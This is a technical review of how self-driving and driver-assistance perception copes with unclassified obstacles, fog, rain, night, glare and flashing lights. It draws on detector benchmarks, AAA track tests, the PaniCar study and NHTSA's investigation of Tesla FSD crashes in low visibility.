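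*BD-HazardVLM* (2026) tested three openly available models on road scenes in Bangladesh and found that they could recognise broad hazards but were weak at anticipating hidden risks. Neither study tested the strongest current models, so their results don't show the limits of the approach.

### Detecting an obstacle without naming it

A car can avoid the class list by measuring which parts of the space ahead are occupied. Pinggera and colleagues did this by comparing images from two cameras to find shapes that rise above the road. Newer systems often use an occupancy grid, which divides the surroundings into cells and estimates whether each is empty or occupied, and sometimes how its contents are moving. *LEGO-Motion* (2025) notes that grids can represent irregular objects that fit badly into boxes. A detailed three-dimensional grid takes too much computation for real-time use, so many systems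 use a flat grid seen from above.

CODA provides some evidence for this approach. Li and colleagues tested their four-step search as a detector on scenes selected without it. It found 44.9% of the large unusual objects at an IoU of 0.5, while Faster R-CNN found 8.3%. They did not report how many false alarms it made.

The advantage seems to come from lidar, not just from dropping the class names. Li and colleagues also tested the part of Faster R-CNN that proposes boxes around anything object-like before the detector names it. Even with 1,000 boxes per image, it found only 16.2% of CODA's objects, while a RetinaNet detector trained on the same images found 25.2% with an average of 86 boxes per image. The proposal stage had learned what an object looks like from the same limited set of labels, whereas lidar picks up anything that reflects the laser, labelled or not.

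Grids can fail in unfamiliar surroundings too, particularly if a trained model estimates them from camera images. *OccAny* (2026) presents a model that works on scenes unlike its training data and doesn't need calibrated cameras. The model performed better than general-purpose models for reconstructing shape, and about as well as some methods trained on the test datasets.

Recognising which occupied cells contain something unfamiliar is a separate problem. The method in Zhang, Duan and colleagues' *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2025) gave an unfamiliar cell a higher anomaly score than a familiar one roughly two times in three (65.5%, where random guessing would give 50%). A car could still avoid an obstacle it mistook for a familiar one, as long as the grid marked the space as occupied.

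### What the planner loses without the word "person"

Knowing that something is in the way is often enough for emergency braking, but predicting what it will do is harder. A person standing at the kerb and a bollard both have a measured speed of zero, but the person may step into the road. Whenever Uber's software labelled the woman in Tempe "other" and had no usable tracking history for her, it predicted that she would stay still.

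Suppose someone is standing 1.5 metres from the lane, 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. She starts walking towards the lane at 1.5 metres per second and reaches it after one second, when the car is 11 metres away. If the car reacts only then, takes 0.4 seconds to process the change and brakes at 9 m/s², it reaches her path at about 35 km/h. If it had recognised her as a pedestrian earlier and slowed to 30 km/h by the time it was 25 metres away, it would be almost 17 metres away when she entered the lane and would need only about 7 metres to stop.

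A cautious planner could treat every unknown object as a person who might move. Cruise's software did something similar after a collision, when the car was supposed to be stopping anyway. In ordinary traffic, the same rule could make a car slow down for every rubbish bag on the pavement. *Don't double it* (2026) describes this problem for road users hidden from view, where planning for the worst case can bring dense traffic to a standstill or make the car dangerously unpredictable to others.

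Combining the methods probably provides most of the benefit. *Integrating Specialized and Generic Agent Motion Prediction with Dynamic Occupancy Grid Maps* (2026) uses class information to predict the movement of vehicles and a grid to cover everything else, but it describes unclassified objects as a significant challenge. A planner could brake for any solid object in its path, whatever the label, and use the label to decide how much room to leave for objects beside the path. It would still need to ignore harmless objects such as drifting plastic bags, or the needless braking that led to the NHTSA investigations would return.

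Another option is to reject unfamiliar inputs, as the openly documented braking system SMIRK does, but that could also reject an unusual-looking person. Someone carrying a mattress across the road is a useful test case. Testers should record separately whether the system marks the space as occupied, reports a person and predicts that the obstacle will keep moving. They could then repeat the run with the mattress on a motorised platform and no person behind it. The car should stop both times, and comparing the recorded outputs would show how much the system still depends on detecting a human shape.

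## Image test sets for fog, rain, snow and night

Bad weather and darkness can hide even an adult crossing an ordinary street. To measure how often detectors miss people and vehicles in these conditions, testers collect photographs taken in bad weather, drive the same route in good and bad weather, or use software to add weather to clear images. Real images show actual weather, but the traffic, the place and often the camera change too. Adding weather with software leaves the rest of the scene unchanged, but the result may not resemble real weather closely enough.

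### What weather does to the sensors

Fog consists of tiny water drops that scatter light. Some of the light from a pedestrian never reaches the camera, and scattered daylight reaches it instead, so distant objects fade into a uniform grey. Falling rain adds streaks and a thinner haze, and the wet road reflects headlights. A drop on the lens or windscreen bends the light and blurs one patch of the picture. It can hide a person for so many frames that tracking can no longer estimate where the person is. Snowflakes near the camera cover parts of the scene, and snow on the ground makes the road and the pavement look alike. At night the camera collects little light, which makes the image noisy. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anyone who is moving.

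Fog also weakens and scatters lidar pulses. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) states that this distorts the measured shape and position of objects and can make objects appear where there are none. Fog hardly affects radar, because radar wavelengths are much longer than the width of a fog droplet. Heavy rain weakens radar echoes and adds some false ones, but radar is generally less affected than cameras or lidar.

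### How fog reduces contrast

To add fog to clear photographs, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, used the standard formula for daytime fog. It gives the brightness I that the camera records at each pixel:

I = R·t + L·(1 − t), with t = e^(−βd)

Here R is the brightness of the object in clear air, L the brightness of the fog, d the distance in metres and β the density of the fog. The value t is the share of the object's light that gets through. For two objects at the same distance, the fog adds the same amount of light to both, so the difference between them shrinks to:

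contrast in fog = contrast in clear air × e^(−βd)

Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which t falls to 5%, which is 2.996/β. A visibility of 100 metres therefore means a β of about 0.03 per metre.

Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat stands in front of a wall. On the camera's scale from 0 to 255, the coat has a brightness of 40, the wall 120 and the fog 200. The table shows what the camera records at 22 and 60 metres, the distances that Feifel and colleagues' braking formula gave for 30 and 60 km/h on a slippery road:

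| Visibility | Distance | Light getting through | Coat | Wall | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | Any | 100% | 40 | 120 | 80 |
| 100 m | 22 m | 52% | 117 | 159 | 41 |
| 100 m | 60 m | 17% | 174 | 187 | 13 |
| 50 m | 60 m | 3% | 196 | 198 | 2 |

Camera noise can easily hide a difference of two levels. Lidar light crosses the fog twice, so by the same formula, when visibility is 100 metres, only about 3% of it would get through the fog to an object 60 metres away and back.

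The formula assumes uniform fog lit evenly by daylight. At night, headlights mainly light the fog just in front of the car, so the formula does not apply.

### Collecting, pairing and rendering

Three widely used image sets show the different ways to build such a test:

| Image set | Source | Bad-weather images | Matching clear image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN | Web searches | About 1,000 | None |
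| ACDC | Drives in Switzerland | 4,006 | Same place, different traffic |
| Foggy Cityscapes | Software adds fog to street photographs | 20,550 | Identical scene |

For *DAWN*, Kenk and Hassaballah (2020) searched Google and Bing for words such as "foggy" and "sandstorm" and sorted the results into fog, rain, snow and sand. The photographs come from several countries and many cameras, but people probably post the most dramatic ones, and search engines may favour those too. Without a clear-weather photograph of each scene, testers can't tell whether a detector failed because of the weather, the place or a poor camera.

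DAWN is also mainly a vehicle test. Of its 7,845 labelled objects, 82% are cars and 6% are people. That is about 480 people, or 120 for each type of weather if they are evenly spread. A miss rate near 50% measured on 120 people is uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way.

*ACDC* (Sakaridis, Wang and colleagues, 2021) has 1,000 images each of fog, rain and snow and 1,006 of night. The team drove the same routes in bad and good conditions and matched the images by satellite positioning. Each recording contains only one of these conditions, and the team kept only the parts where it was intense. This makes the four conditions easy to compare but leaves out combinations such as rain at night.

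The clear views also improve the labels. Annotators first labelled what they could make out in the bad-weather image. They then used the clear view and the surrounding video to label more of it, and recorded which areas had needed this help. The labels can therefore include people whom nobody could recognise in the bad-weather image alone. Labelling took an average of 3.3 hours per image.

However, the paired images match only in location. Different people and cars were on the road each time, and the camera was behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow but in front of it at night and in clear weather. Sakaridis and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN, trained on the clear Cityscapes street photographs. Its average precision was 25.9 on the clear ACDC images and 29.2 on the snowy ones. Snow presumably doesn't help a detector, so the snowy images must have contained easier objects. For people,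 average precision was 22.1 in clear weather and 22.8 across the four bad conditions combined. A detector trained on one set of clear photographs can evidently perform poorly on another, even without bad weather.

Foggy Cityscapes avoids this problem because the software changes only the fog. Sakaridis and colleagues estimated the distance of each pixel by comparing the views of two cameras, filled the gaps in those estimates and applied the fog formula. They made versions with visibility from 600 metres down to 50 metres. The original labels remain valid, so testers can see which detections disappear as the fog thickens.

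The results looked wrong for sunny scenes, because sharp shadows don't occur in thick fog. The software also sometimes misjudged the brightness of the fog. Sakaridis and colleagues therefore selected a high-quality subset of 550 images with overcast skies and correctly estimated fog brightness. They did not check the other 20,000 images this way.

### Is rendered weather realistic enough?

Rendered fog has some value for training. Sakaridis and colleagues retrained a segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes, on 498 of the high-quality images. Its score on 101 real foggy photographs rose from 34.9 to 37.8 out of 100.

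Training on artificial weather that looks real to people can still make a detector worse. Mohamed and Huang corrected two common flaws in rendered fog: unnatural colour tints and distant areas that stayed clear. In 440 comparisons, people preferred their images to those of an established method 93% of the time. But with the usual settings, a detector trained on these images and then on real fog did worse than one trained on real fog alone. After they increased the learning rate tenfold, it did better by at most 1.2 points on a 100-point scale.

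If one detector beats another on a test set of rendered fog, it should also do so in real fog. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compared segmentation models' scores on artificially altered images with their scores on the real images in ACDC. The overall correlation was 0.76, where 1 is perfect. It was 0.87 for snow but only 0.27 for night, so scores on darkened images are a weak predictor of which model will do best at night. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) made a similar comparison and found only weak correlations for fog and changes in brightness.

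Both papers still conclude that artificial alterations are a reliable substitute for real weather. That conclusion seems too strong for fog and night, two of the conditions in which a car most needs testing. However, these alterations were simple filters that ignore distance, so the result isn't direct evidence against images made with the fog formula.

Testers can at least check rendered weather against measurements. *CrowdCC* (2026), a test of crowd-counting software, adjusts its artificial rain and snow until two measured properties of each are within the range found in real photographs. It points out that matching these properties doesn't show that the models would rank in the same order in real weather.

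### Trained on clear days, tested in bad weather

Three studies from November 2026 use real and rendered weather to address different questions. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) measured how much performance a detector loses if its training includes no bad weather. They trained five detectors (Faster R-CNN, DETR and three YOLO models) on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large set of dashcam images, and tested them on clear BDD100K images and on ACDC. The classes were cars, buses, trucks and people.

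All five did worst at night, when their average precision fell by 50 to 63%. Rain cost them 19 to 35% and snow 16 to 24%, while fog cost no more than 3%. The averages hide large differences between classes, as the results for YOLO11m, the detector with the highest scores, show:

| Condition | Average loss | Cars | Buses | Trucks | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
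| Rain | 24% | 6% | 52% | 21% | 24% |
| Snow | 24% | 0% | 58% | 38% | 10% |
| Night | 54% | 22% | 78% | 91% | 35% |

The average gives each class equal weight, however rare it is. The night images contain 2,000 cars and 829 people but only 57 buses and 22 trucks, so those 79 vehicles determine half of the night score. Averaged over cars and people only, the loss at night would be about 27%, half the published figure. In fog, by contrast, YOLO11m scored higher on the 23 buses than it did on buses in clear weather, which partly offset its loss on people in the average.

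The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of weather from that of place and camera, because the clear images come from BDD100K and the bad-weather images were filmed on Swiss roads with a different camera. ACDC's own clear images would have been a better baseline, and a large set of them has labels. The rain results are less certain than the rest because Mahin and colleagues list 1,661 rain images, although ACDC has only 1,000, and don't explain the difference. They also trained each detector only once, so they couldn't measure how much the scores vary between training runs.

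Faster R-CNN kept the largest share of its clear-weather score, 80% compared with 75% for YOLO11m, so Mahin and colleagues rate it the most robust. But YOLO11m scored higher in clear weather and still had the higher average in all four conditions. At night, YOLO11m scored 31.7 out of 100 and Faster R-CNN about 27.8. For a buyer choosing between them, the scores in bad weather are a better guide than the share each model retained.

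DETR came last on both measures, but it scored only 28 even in clear weather. Mahin and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of training rounds for every detector. DETR usually needs a lower rate and much longer training, so its low scores are weak evidence about its design.

They also compared confidence scores with actual success rates. The average gap stayed below 3 percentage points for the YOLO models in all conditions but grew from 20 to 28 points for Faster R-CNN in rain. The YOLO gaps may be misleadingly small. Detectors produce many boxes with scores near zero, nearly all of them wrong, and including these boxes would pull the average gap towards zero even if the high scores were unreliable.

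### Mapping the conditions a detector can handle

Real bad weather often combines several conditions, but ACDC doesn't include such combinations. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added fog, low light, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground to 7,481 images from KITTI, another public set of driving scenes. Each condition had nine levels, from none to full strength. Combining up to three conditions at a time, without mixing rain and falling snow, gave 4,201 settings.

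They then tested three existing detectors, YOLO11s, Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR-L, without retraining them. To pass at a given setting, a detector needed an F1 score of at least 0.65 on vehicles:

F1 = 2 × vehicles found / (2 × vehicles found + misses + false alarms)

If a detector finds two of four vehicles and makes no false detections, its F1 is 4/6, or 0.67, and it passes. If it finds only one, its F1 is 2/5, or 0.40.

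YOLO11s passed at 3,007 settings, Faster R-CNN at 2,266 and RT-DETR-L at 489. The low count makes RT-DETR-L look much worse than it is, because it scored 0.70 in clear conditions, barely above the requirement, and even mild weather could make it fail. YOLO11s scored 0.78 in clear conditions.

The detectors' ranking sometimes changed. In fog with a visibility of about 100 metres and the lowest light, RT-DETR-L scored 0.667, Faster R-CNN 0.663 and YOLO11s 0.643. Only YOLO11s, the best detector in clear weather, failed. These differences are small, though, and such reversals were uncommon between the two stronger detectors. YOLO11s passed at 769 settings where Faster R-CNN failed, and the reverse happened at only 28.

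Testing every setting takes a lot of computing, so Li and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that estimates the score at untested settings and how uncertain each estimate is. After each test, the method picks the setting that should most reduce the uncertainty about which settings pass, and tests it next. For combinations of three conditions, it stopped after an average of 69 of the 729 possible tests. In 188 of 190 trials, it had by then misclassified at most 5% of the passing settings and at most 5% of the failing ones.

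The two exceptions matter for safety because the method can miss a small area of failure, even though it works well for large ones. Faster R-CNN failed at only six settings in one case and thirteen in the other, and in both cases the method had marked one of the failing settings as a pass.

When Li and colleagues used one detector's map to predict a second detector's results, 34.5% of the predictions were wrong, compared with about 1% when they used the second detector's own map. A car maker that replaces its detector would therefore need to repeat the tests.

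Each map is also an average over thousands of scenes, and individual scenes vary a lot. In three consecutive frames with light fog and slightly reduced light, each containing four vehicles, YOLO11s found two vehicles, then one, then two, so it passed, failed and passed again within a fraction of a second. Li and colleagues tried to predict the map for a new frame from other frames of the same drive. They classified 78% of the settings correctly without testing the new frame and 82% after testing it in four conditions. Even after those four tests, they predicted a pass at 16% of the settings where the detector failed.

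These results cover only vehicles and exclude the smallest and most distant ones. The weather was rendered, and Li and colleagues leave open whether the maps hold for natural weather on a new route. They used a detection threshold of 0.25 throughout, so a detector might pass at some of the settings it failed if the threshold were different.

### A separate threshold for each kind of weather

Taylor and colleagues, whose night-time results with YOLOv8 appeared earlier, changed the threshold and left the detector alone. They wanted it to miss no more than 20% of objects on average in each kind of weather. For each one, they took a set of labelled images and chose the highest threshold that satisfied:

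(n × M + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 0.20

Here n is the number of images and M is the average share of objects missed per image. The formula adds one imaginary image in which the detector misses every object, as a margin for the next image. With 128 foggy images, half of those used from DAWN, the detector can miss at most an average of 19.4% of objects per image. With 20 images, the limit would fall to 16%.

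They repeated this on 200 random splits of the DAWN images, choosing the thresholds on one half and testing them on the other. With a separate threshold for each kind of weather, the detector missed an average of 18.8 to 19.4% of objects, depending on the weather, and gave 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. It missed 25.1% of objects in fog when a single threshold was used for all weather, and exceeded the limit in 98% of the splits.

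The 20% limit is an average over all objects, so meeting it does not guarantee anything about a particular pedestrian or about pedestrians as a group. Only 6% of the objects in DAWN are people, so a detector could miss most of them and still meet the limit. Testers who care about pedestrians would have to set a separate limit for them, which would require many more labelled people than DAWN contains.

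The guarantee also requires the images a car's camera records in use to resemble those used to choose the threshold, so it may not hold in a new city or thicker fog. The car also needs a way to determine the weather, and Taylor and colleagues could not reliably identify fog from the camera image alone.

Weather-specific thresholds were less useful for balancing misses against false alarms. Taylor and colleagues counted each miss as equal to a fixed number of false alarms. The combined total was between 2% lower and 3% higher with separate thresholds than with a single one.

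### Where the rankings agree

Night was the hardest condition in every comparison that included it. All five of Mahin and colleagues' detectors did worst at night, as did both detectors that Sakaridis and colleagues trained on clear Cityscapes images and tested on ACDC. Taylor and colleagues found that a threshold chosen on clear days missed far too much at night. Li and colleagues' results can't show whether low light is harder than fog, because their two settings at full strength are not equivalent in severity.

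The studies disagree about fog. It barely lowered Mahin and colleagues' average scores, but it was the hardest of DAWN's four conditions at the single threshold Taylor and colleagues used. Sakaridis and colleagues used the same collection as Mahin and colleagues but found fog the hardest condition after night. The two teams trained on different clear images and averaged over different classes, one using eight and the other four. Fog also affects distant objects far more than near ones, so its rank depends on how far away the labelled objects are. A ranking of conditions would be more informative if testers reported it for people at a stated distance.

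The studies only partly agree about detectors. A YOLO model had the best overall results in both comparisons, but Faster R-CNN lost less of its clear-weather score and could score higher than YOLO11s in difficult combinations. The model versions and training differed, and RT-DETR-L is a much newer design than DETR, so these results do not show that one type of detector is generally better in bad weather.

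### What a lower threshold cannot recover

Darkness and bad weather seem to cause misses more than false alarms. In Mahin and colleagues' test, YOLO11m's recall for people fell from 55% to 36% at night, while its precision hardly changed, from 75% to 74%. They don't give the threshold behind these figures, and it may have differed between conditions. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) reports the same pattern for drone detectors. It compared identical artificial scenes with and without bad weather, and found that the weather mostly lowered confidence scores for drones below the detection threshold rather than producing false detections.

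Lowering the threshold helps if the detector still produces a box for the person but gives it a low score. In the example above, the pedestrian at 60 metres in the thinner fog differs from the wall by 13 brightness levels, which may be enough for a weak detection. In the thicker fog the difference is two levels, and the detector may not produce a box at any score.

False alarms rise steeply as the threshold nears the point where lowering it finds no more real objects. Taylor and colleagues' detector had no matching box for 11 to 18% of objects, so its miss rate could not fall below that. A miss-rate limit of 20% is close to this minimum, so at night the detector had to accept almost every weak box and produced up to 117 false alarms per image. No threshold could have met a limit of 10%.

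A detector may miss a person at night even when the image contains some trace of them, because it hasn't learned what people look like in the dark. When Sakaridis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on ACDC's night training set, which has only 400 images, its score at night nearly doubled, from 14.4 to 27.9. Training on foggy images raised its score in fog by less, from 19.7 to 28.9.

Training may make up for darkness better than for fog, at least when segmenting people. Sakaridis and colleagues also trained a separate segmentation model for each condition. For people, these models scored 67 out of 100 at night and 54 in fog, whereas scores are usually lower at night. The researchers attribute the poor result in fog to the loss of contrast combined with the small size of distant people in the image.

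ACDC's labels could help to separate the two causes. Testers could score people whom annotators recognised in the bad-weather image separately from those they found only by using the clear view or the video. If a detector misses many people in the first group, better training or a lower detection threshold might fix the problem. For the second group, the car needs another sensor or a lower speed. In the example's thicker fog, slowing from 60 to 30 km/h reduces the distance at which the car must detect the pedestrian from 60 to 22 metres, and the contrast is about ten times as high at the shorter distance.

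## Cars in heavy rain, glare and flashing lights

Image test sets measure only the detector's output. In a complete car, wipers clear the windscreen, radar readings may agree or conflict with the camera's, and the software may warn the driver that the camera's view is too poor. Few published tests put complete cars through bad weather, and several of those use a dummy car as the target instead of a pedestrian.

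### Spraying water on the windscreen

AAA's *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021) tested four 2020 crossovers: a Buick Enclave, Hyundai Santa Fe, Toyota RAV4 and Volkswagen Tiguan. Engineers drove them at 25 and 35 mph (40 and 56 km/h) towards a soft dummy car stopped in the lane. In simulated rain, they hit the dummy in 17% of runs at 25 mph and 33% at 35 mph.

To simulate rain, a rig in the test car's cargo area fed water to a nozzle that sprayed the whole windscreen from above, according to the trade magazine Automotive Testing Technology International. No water reached the road or the tyres. AAA's *Rained Out* compares the spray to moderate or heavy rain.

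This arrangement tests little besides the camera. The tyres kept their dry grip, so a slippery road can't explain the collisions. Any radar in the front of the car had a clear path to the target, but the cars still hit it in up to a third of runs. This suggests that radar could not always make up for a blurred camera image.

Real rain would also lengthen the stopping distance. A car travelling at 35 mph needs about 14 metres to stop if it brakes at 9 m/s² on a dry road, and almost 25 metres if it brakes at 5 m/s² on a wet road. The detector would therefore have to find the target from farther away, through more rain and a wet windscreen.

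AAA also stamped the windscreens with a mixture of dead insects, dirt and water. None of those runs ended in a collision at either speed. The cars could evidently stop for this target with a partly blocked camera, so the spray probably caused the failures in the rain runs. Unlike dirt, which covers the same few spots in every frame, running water distorts a different part of the image each time.

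These results are five years old and do not directly cover pedestrians. A person seen from the front covers roughly a third of the area of a car's rear and returns a much weaker radar echo, so a pedestrian would probably be harder to detect through the same spray.

### Why a pedestrian dummy in the rain is hard to arrange

Newer official tests do not fill this gap. In its 2026 rules, Euro NCAP asks carmakers to show that their systems work in rain, fog and dirt, but mostly with data from public roads. Perez, Aparicio and colleagues describe the requirement as one of "function availability" in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*. Availability alone would be weak evidence that a system works, because a braking system can stay switched on while water covers its camera.

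Perez and colleagues tested a production-grade camera and radar on a test track, again with cars as targets. The camera detected the target much less often in darkness, while the radar's results barely changed. They did not test rain or fog, but they expect both to have a significant effect. They still conclude that carmakers can meet most of the new requirements by adjusting the control software instead of fitting better sensors. That seems optimistic, given the camera's results at night and the lack of weather tests.

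They also left out changes to the target's appearance, for a reason that applies to rain tests as well. Test dummies have a specified appearance and radar echo, close enough to a real person's for a detector to treat them as people. If testers alter a dummy, they can't be sure the detector still will. Water could cause the same problem by darkening a dummy's clothes and soaking into its foam. Testers would need to compare a wet dummy with a wet volunteer, with the car parked, before blaming the car for a miss.

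A convincing test would spray water along the whole approach, wet the road, and record how far away the car first detects the dummy and whether it stops. Testers could then repeat the runs with only the windscreen wet, as in AAA's test, and with only the road wet, to find out which causes the loss in performance.

### How bright lights and water hide a person

Dry asphalt is rough and scatters headlight beams in all directions, including back towards the car. A film of water fills the hollows and makes the surface more like a mirror. Most of the car's own light then bounces forward, so the road and its markings look black. Light from oncoming cars bounces towards the camera and forms a bright streak under each headlight. Someone crossing in front of a streak may appear only as a dark gap in it.

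Drops on the windscreen spread the light further because each one bends part of the beam, creating a bright haze around the headlights. The camera also shortens its exposure when a bright light enters the picture, which darkens everything else.

Suppose that a pedestrian in a dark coat has a brightness of 12 on the camera's scale from 0 to 255, and the wall behind has a brightness of 36. An oncoming car appears, and at the normal exposure its scattered light would add 240 to both. The camera can record no more than 255, so the result depends on the exposure:

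| Exposure | Coat | Wall | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, no oncoming car | 12 | 36 | 24 |
| Normal, with glare | 252 | 255 (limit reached) | 3 |
| Half, with glare | 126 | 138 | 12 |
| One eighth, with glare | 31.5 | 34.5 | 3 |

At the normal exposure, the wall reaches the camera's limit and the pedestrian is nearly invisible against the white. An eighth of that exposure suits the headlights but leaves the pedestrian nearly as dark as the wall. Half the normal exposure keeps the most contrast, although the headlights would appear as white patches. Many car cameras combine several exposures in each frame for this reason. None of the three exposures restores the original difference of 24 levels, and the added light also adds noise.

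Low sun has a similar effect, but it is far brighter than a headlight and can stay in the picture for minutes. A flashing light keeps changing the glare, so an exposure that suits one frame may be wrong for the next.

### Confidence scores that follow a flashing light

In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of flashing lights on object detectors after 16 crashes in which Teslas using the Autopilot driver-assistance system hit parked emergency vehicles. They had no access to Tesla's detector or its recordings of the crashes. They used the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 to film a white Honda Civic for 30 seconds, with blue and red emergency lights switched on for the second half. They then ran four public detectors (YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet) on the video.

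The detectors gave the car steady confidence scores above 0.9 with the lights off, but the scores fluctuated with the lights on, and those of YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and SSD sometimes dropped below 0.4. SSD scored the car at 0.98 in one frame with the lights off and 0.03 in another with them on. Scores also dropped below 0.4 in video from other driver-assistance cameras and from a phone.

To check that the flashing caused the changes, Feldman and colleagues measured how often the scores rose and fell in a video of a blue light. The frequency was about 1.3 times a second, the same as a light sensor recorded from the same kind of lamp. The rhythm disappeared when the lamp was off.

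The effect varied a lot. With the blue lights, Faster R-CNN scored the car above 0.9 in about 90% of frames, but with the blue and red lights, about 20% of its scores were below 0.4. Darkness made the scores less stable. In a series filmed from five metres as night fell, Faster R-CNN's lowest score was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in the dark. Even the lower score would pass a detection threshold of 0.5, so flashing lights at night do not always cause a miss.

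A short gap in detection may not matter if tracking can bridge it. If a light flashes 1.3 times a second and the detector loses the car for a fifth of each cycle, the gap lasts 0.15 seconds, in which a car approaching at 100 km/h travels about 4 metres. Feldman and colleagues ran three tracking programs on Faster R-CNN's detections and concluded, from the trackers' output confidence scores, that tracking did not help. However, a tracker could keep a good estimate of the car's position while those scores still rose and fell, so the result doesn't establish that a complete system would lose the car.

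The study also can't explain the 16 crashes by itself. Feldman and colleagues note that driver distraction was a primary cause, and that investigators would also need to find out why radar did not prevent the crashes. In response to the findings, NHTSA said it knew of driver-assistance systems that had "not responded appropriately" to flashing emergency lights in some circumstances. Tesla said its reward programme for reporting security flaws did not cover changes made to the surroundings to deceive a car.

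The study measured detection only for the car carrying the lights, not for the police officers, paramedics and stranded drivers who often stand next to such a car. The lights might affect detection of these people more, because they are smaller and their scores may be lower to begin with. A follow-up could place a pedestrian dummy at several distances from the lamp, in dark clothes and in the reflective clothing that emergency workers wear. Cars in the IIHS and ADAC tests had trouble with reflective clothing even without a flashing light.

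### A filter that helps one detector more than another

Feldman and colleagues tried four versions of existing software for removing glare from photographs, and none raised a detector's average score by more than 0.01. Several lowered it, although the software is meant to make pictures look better to people.

The researchers' own remedy, Caracetamol, adds a filter that removes the flare from each frame. It also adds a copy of the detector, retrained on night images with artificial emergency lights, to process the filtered frame. The original detector still processes the unfiltered frame, and the software combines both sets of detections to keep everything the original finds.

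They tested the new parts on real videos of emergency vehicles from YouTube:

| Detector | Version | Average score | Scores above 0.5 | Scores above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | Original | 0.50 | 51% | 24% |
| YOLOv3 | Retrained | 0.54 | 89% | 0% |
| YOLOv3 | Filter and retrained | 0.71 | 100% | 7% |
| Faster R-CNN | Original | 0.63 | 71% | 28% |
| Faster R-CNN | Retrained | 0.80 | 91% | 62% |
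| Faster R-CNN | Filter and retrained | 0.81 | 95% | 61% |
| SSD | Original | 0.49 | 47% | 23% |
| SSD | Retrained | 0.40 | 27% | 11% |
| SSD | Filter and retrained | 0.56 | 56% | 21% |

For Faster R-CNN, retraining produced nearly all of the improvement and the filter added little. YOLOv3 needed both. Its scores became much steadier, but fewer of them were above 0.8, so a system with a high detection threshold would have missed the car more often than before. SSD improved only slightly.

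Feldman and colleagues did not report false alarms. Retraining can raise a detector's scores for everything, including shadows and reflections, and combining two sets of detections also combines their false alarms. The gains in the table would matter much less if the new parts also falsely detected cars on an empty road lit by a flashing lamp. A video of such a road would be easy to add to the test.

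Speed is less of a problem. On one graphics processor, the filter took 5 milliseconds per frame and YOLOv3 took another 21, so together they could process 38 frames per second. That figure doesn't include the original detector, which a car would have to run at the same time.

### Nine Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must supervise it and take over when necessary. It relies only on cameras. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2024 after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). In one of them, a Tesla Model Y killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona (*Feds are investigating Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ crashes in reduced visibility*, 2024).

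That crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla filed its report with NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began work the next day on an update to the software that checks whether the cameras' view is good enough. NHTSA calls this software the degradation detection system. Tesla had introduced the system in mid-2021, when it began to drop radar.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million cars. Electrek (2026) describes this as the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall. The opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and six more recent incidents to examine.

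In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before the crash. NHTSA found more crashes with the same pattern in Tesla's answers. In each of those, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Nine crashes show that the problem occurs, but not how often. NHTSA believes the count may be too low, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a consistent search. There is also no published figure for how far FSD has driven in glare, fog or dust, so nobody can say whether it crashes more often in these conditions than human drivers or systems that also use radar.

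### What Tesla has answered

Most of Tesla's side of the case is secret. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first answers confidential permanently, arguing that competitors could use them. Tesla requested the same protection for all of a later reply, so NHTSA had no public version to release, according to the agency's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

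According to NHTSA's summaries, Tesla concluded that its update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. This is a modest claim, since the update could have affected a crash without preventing it, and it implies that the update would have made no difference to the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

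In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla presented "direct photon-counting" as a breakthrough that eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare, according to the document that closed the first stage, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). If the method uses the sensor's raw readings, it could preserve detail that ordinary image processing discards. It could not recover a person from pixels that have already reached their maximum value, and it would not remove fog or dust.

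NHTSA asked for evidence of this in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July. It also requested everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The document is not public, so it can't yet be used to determine whether radar would have prevented any of the crashes.

In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. In the letter, NHTSA also asks for the reasons and any safety tests, and asks Tesla to reconcile the system's limits with public statements such as "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions".

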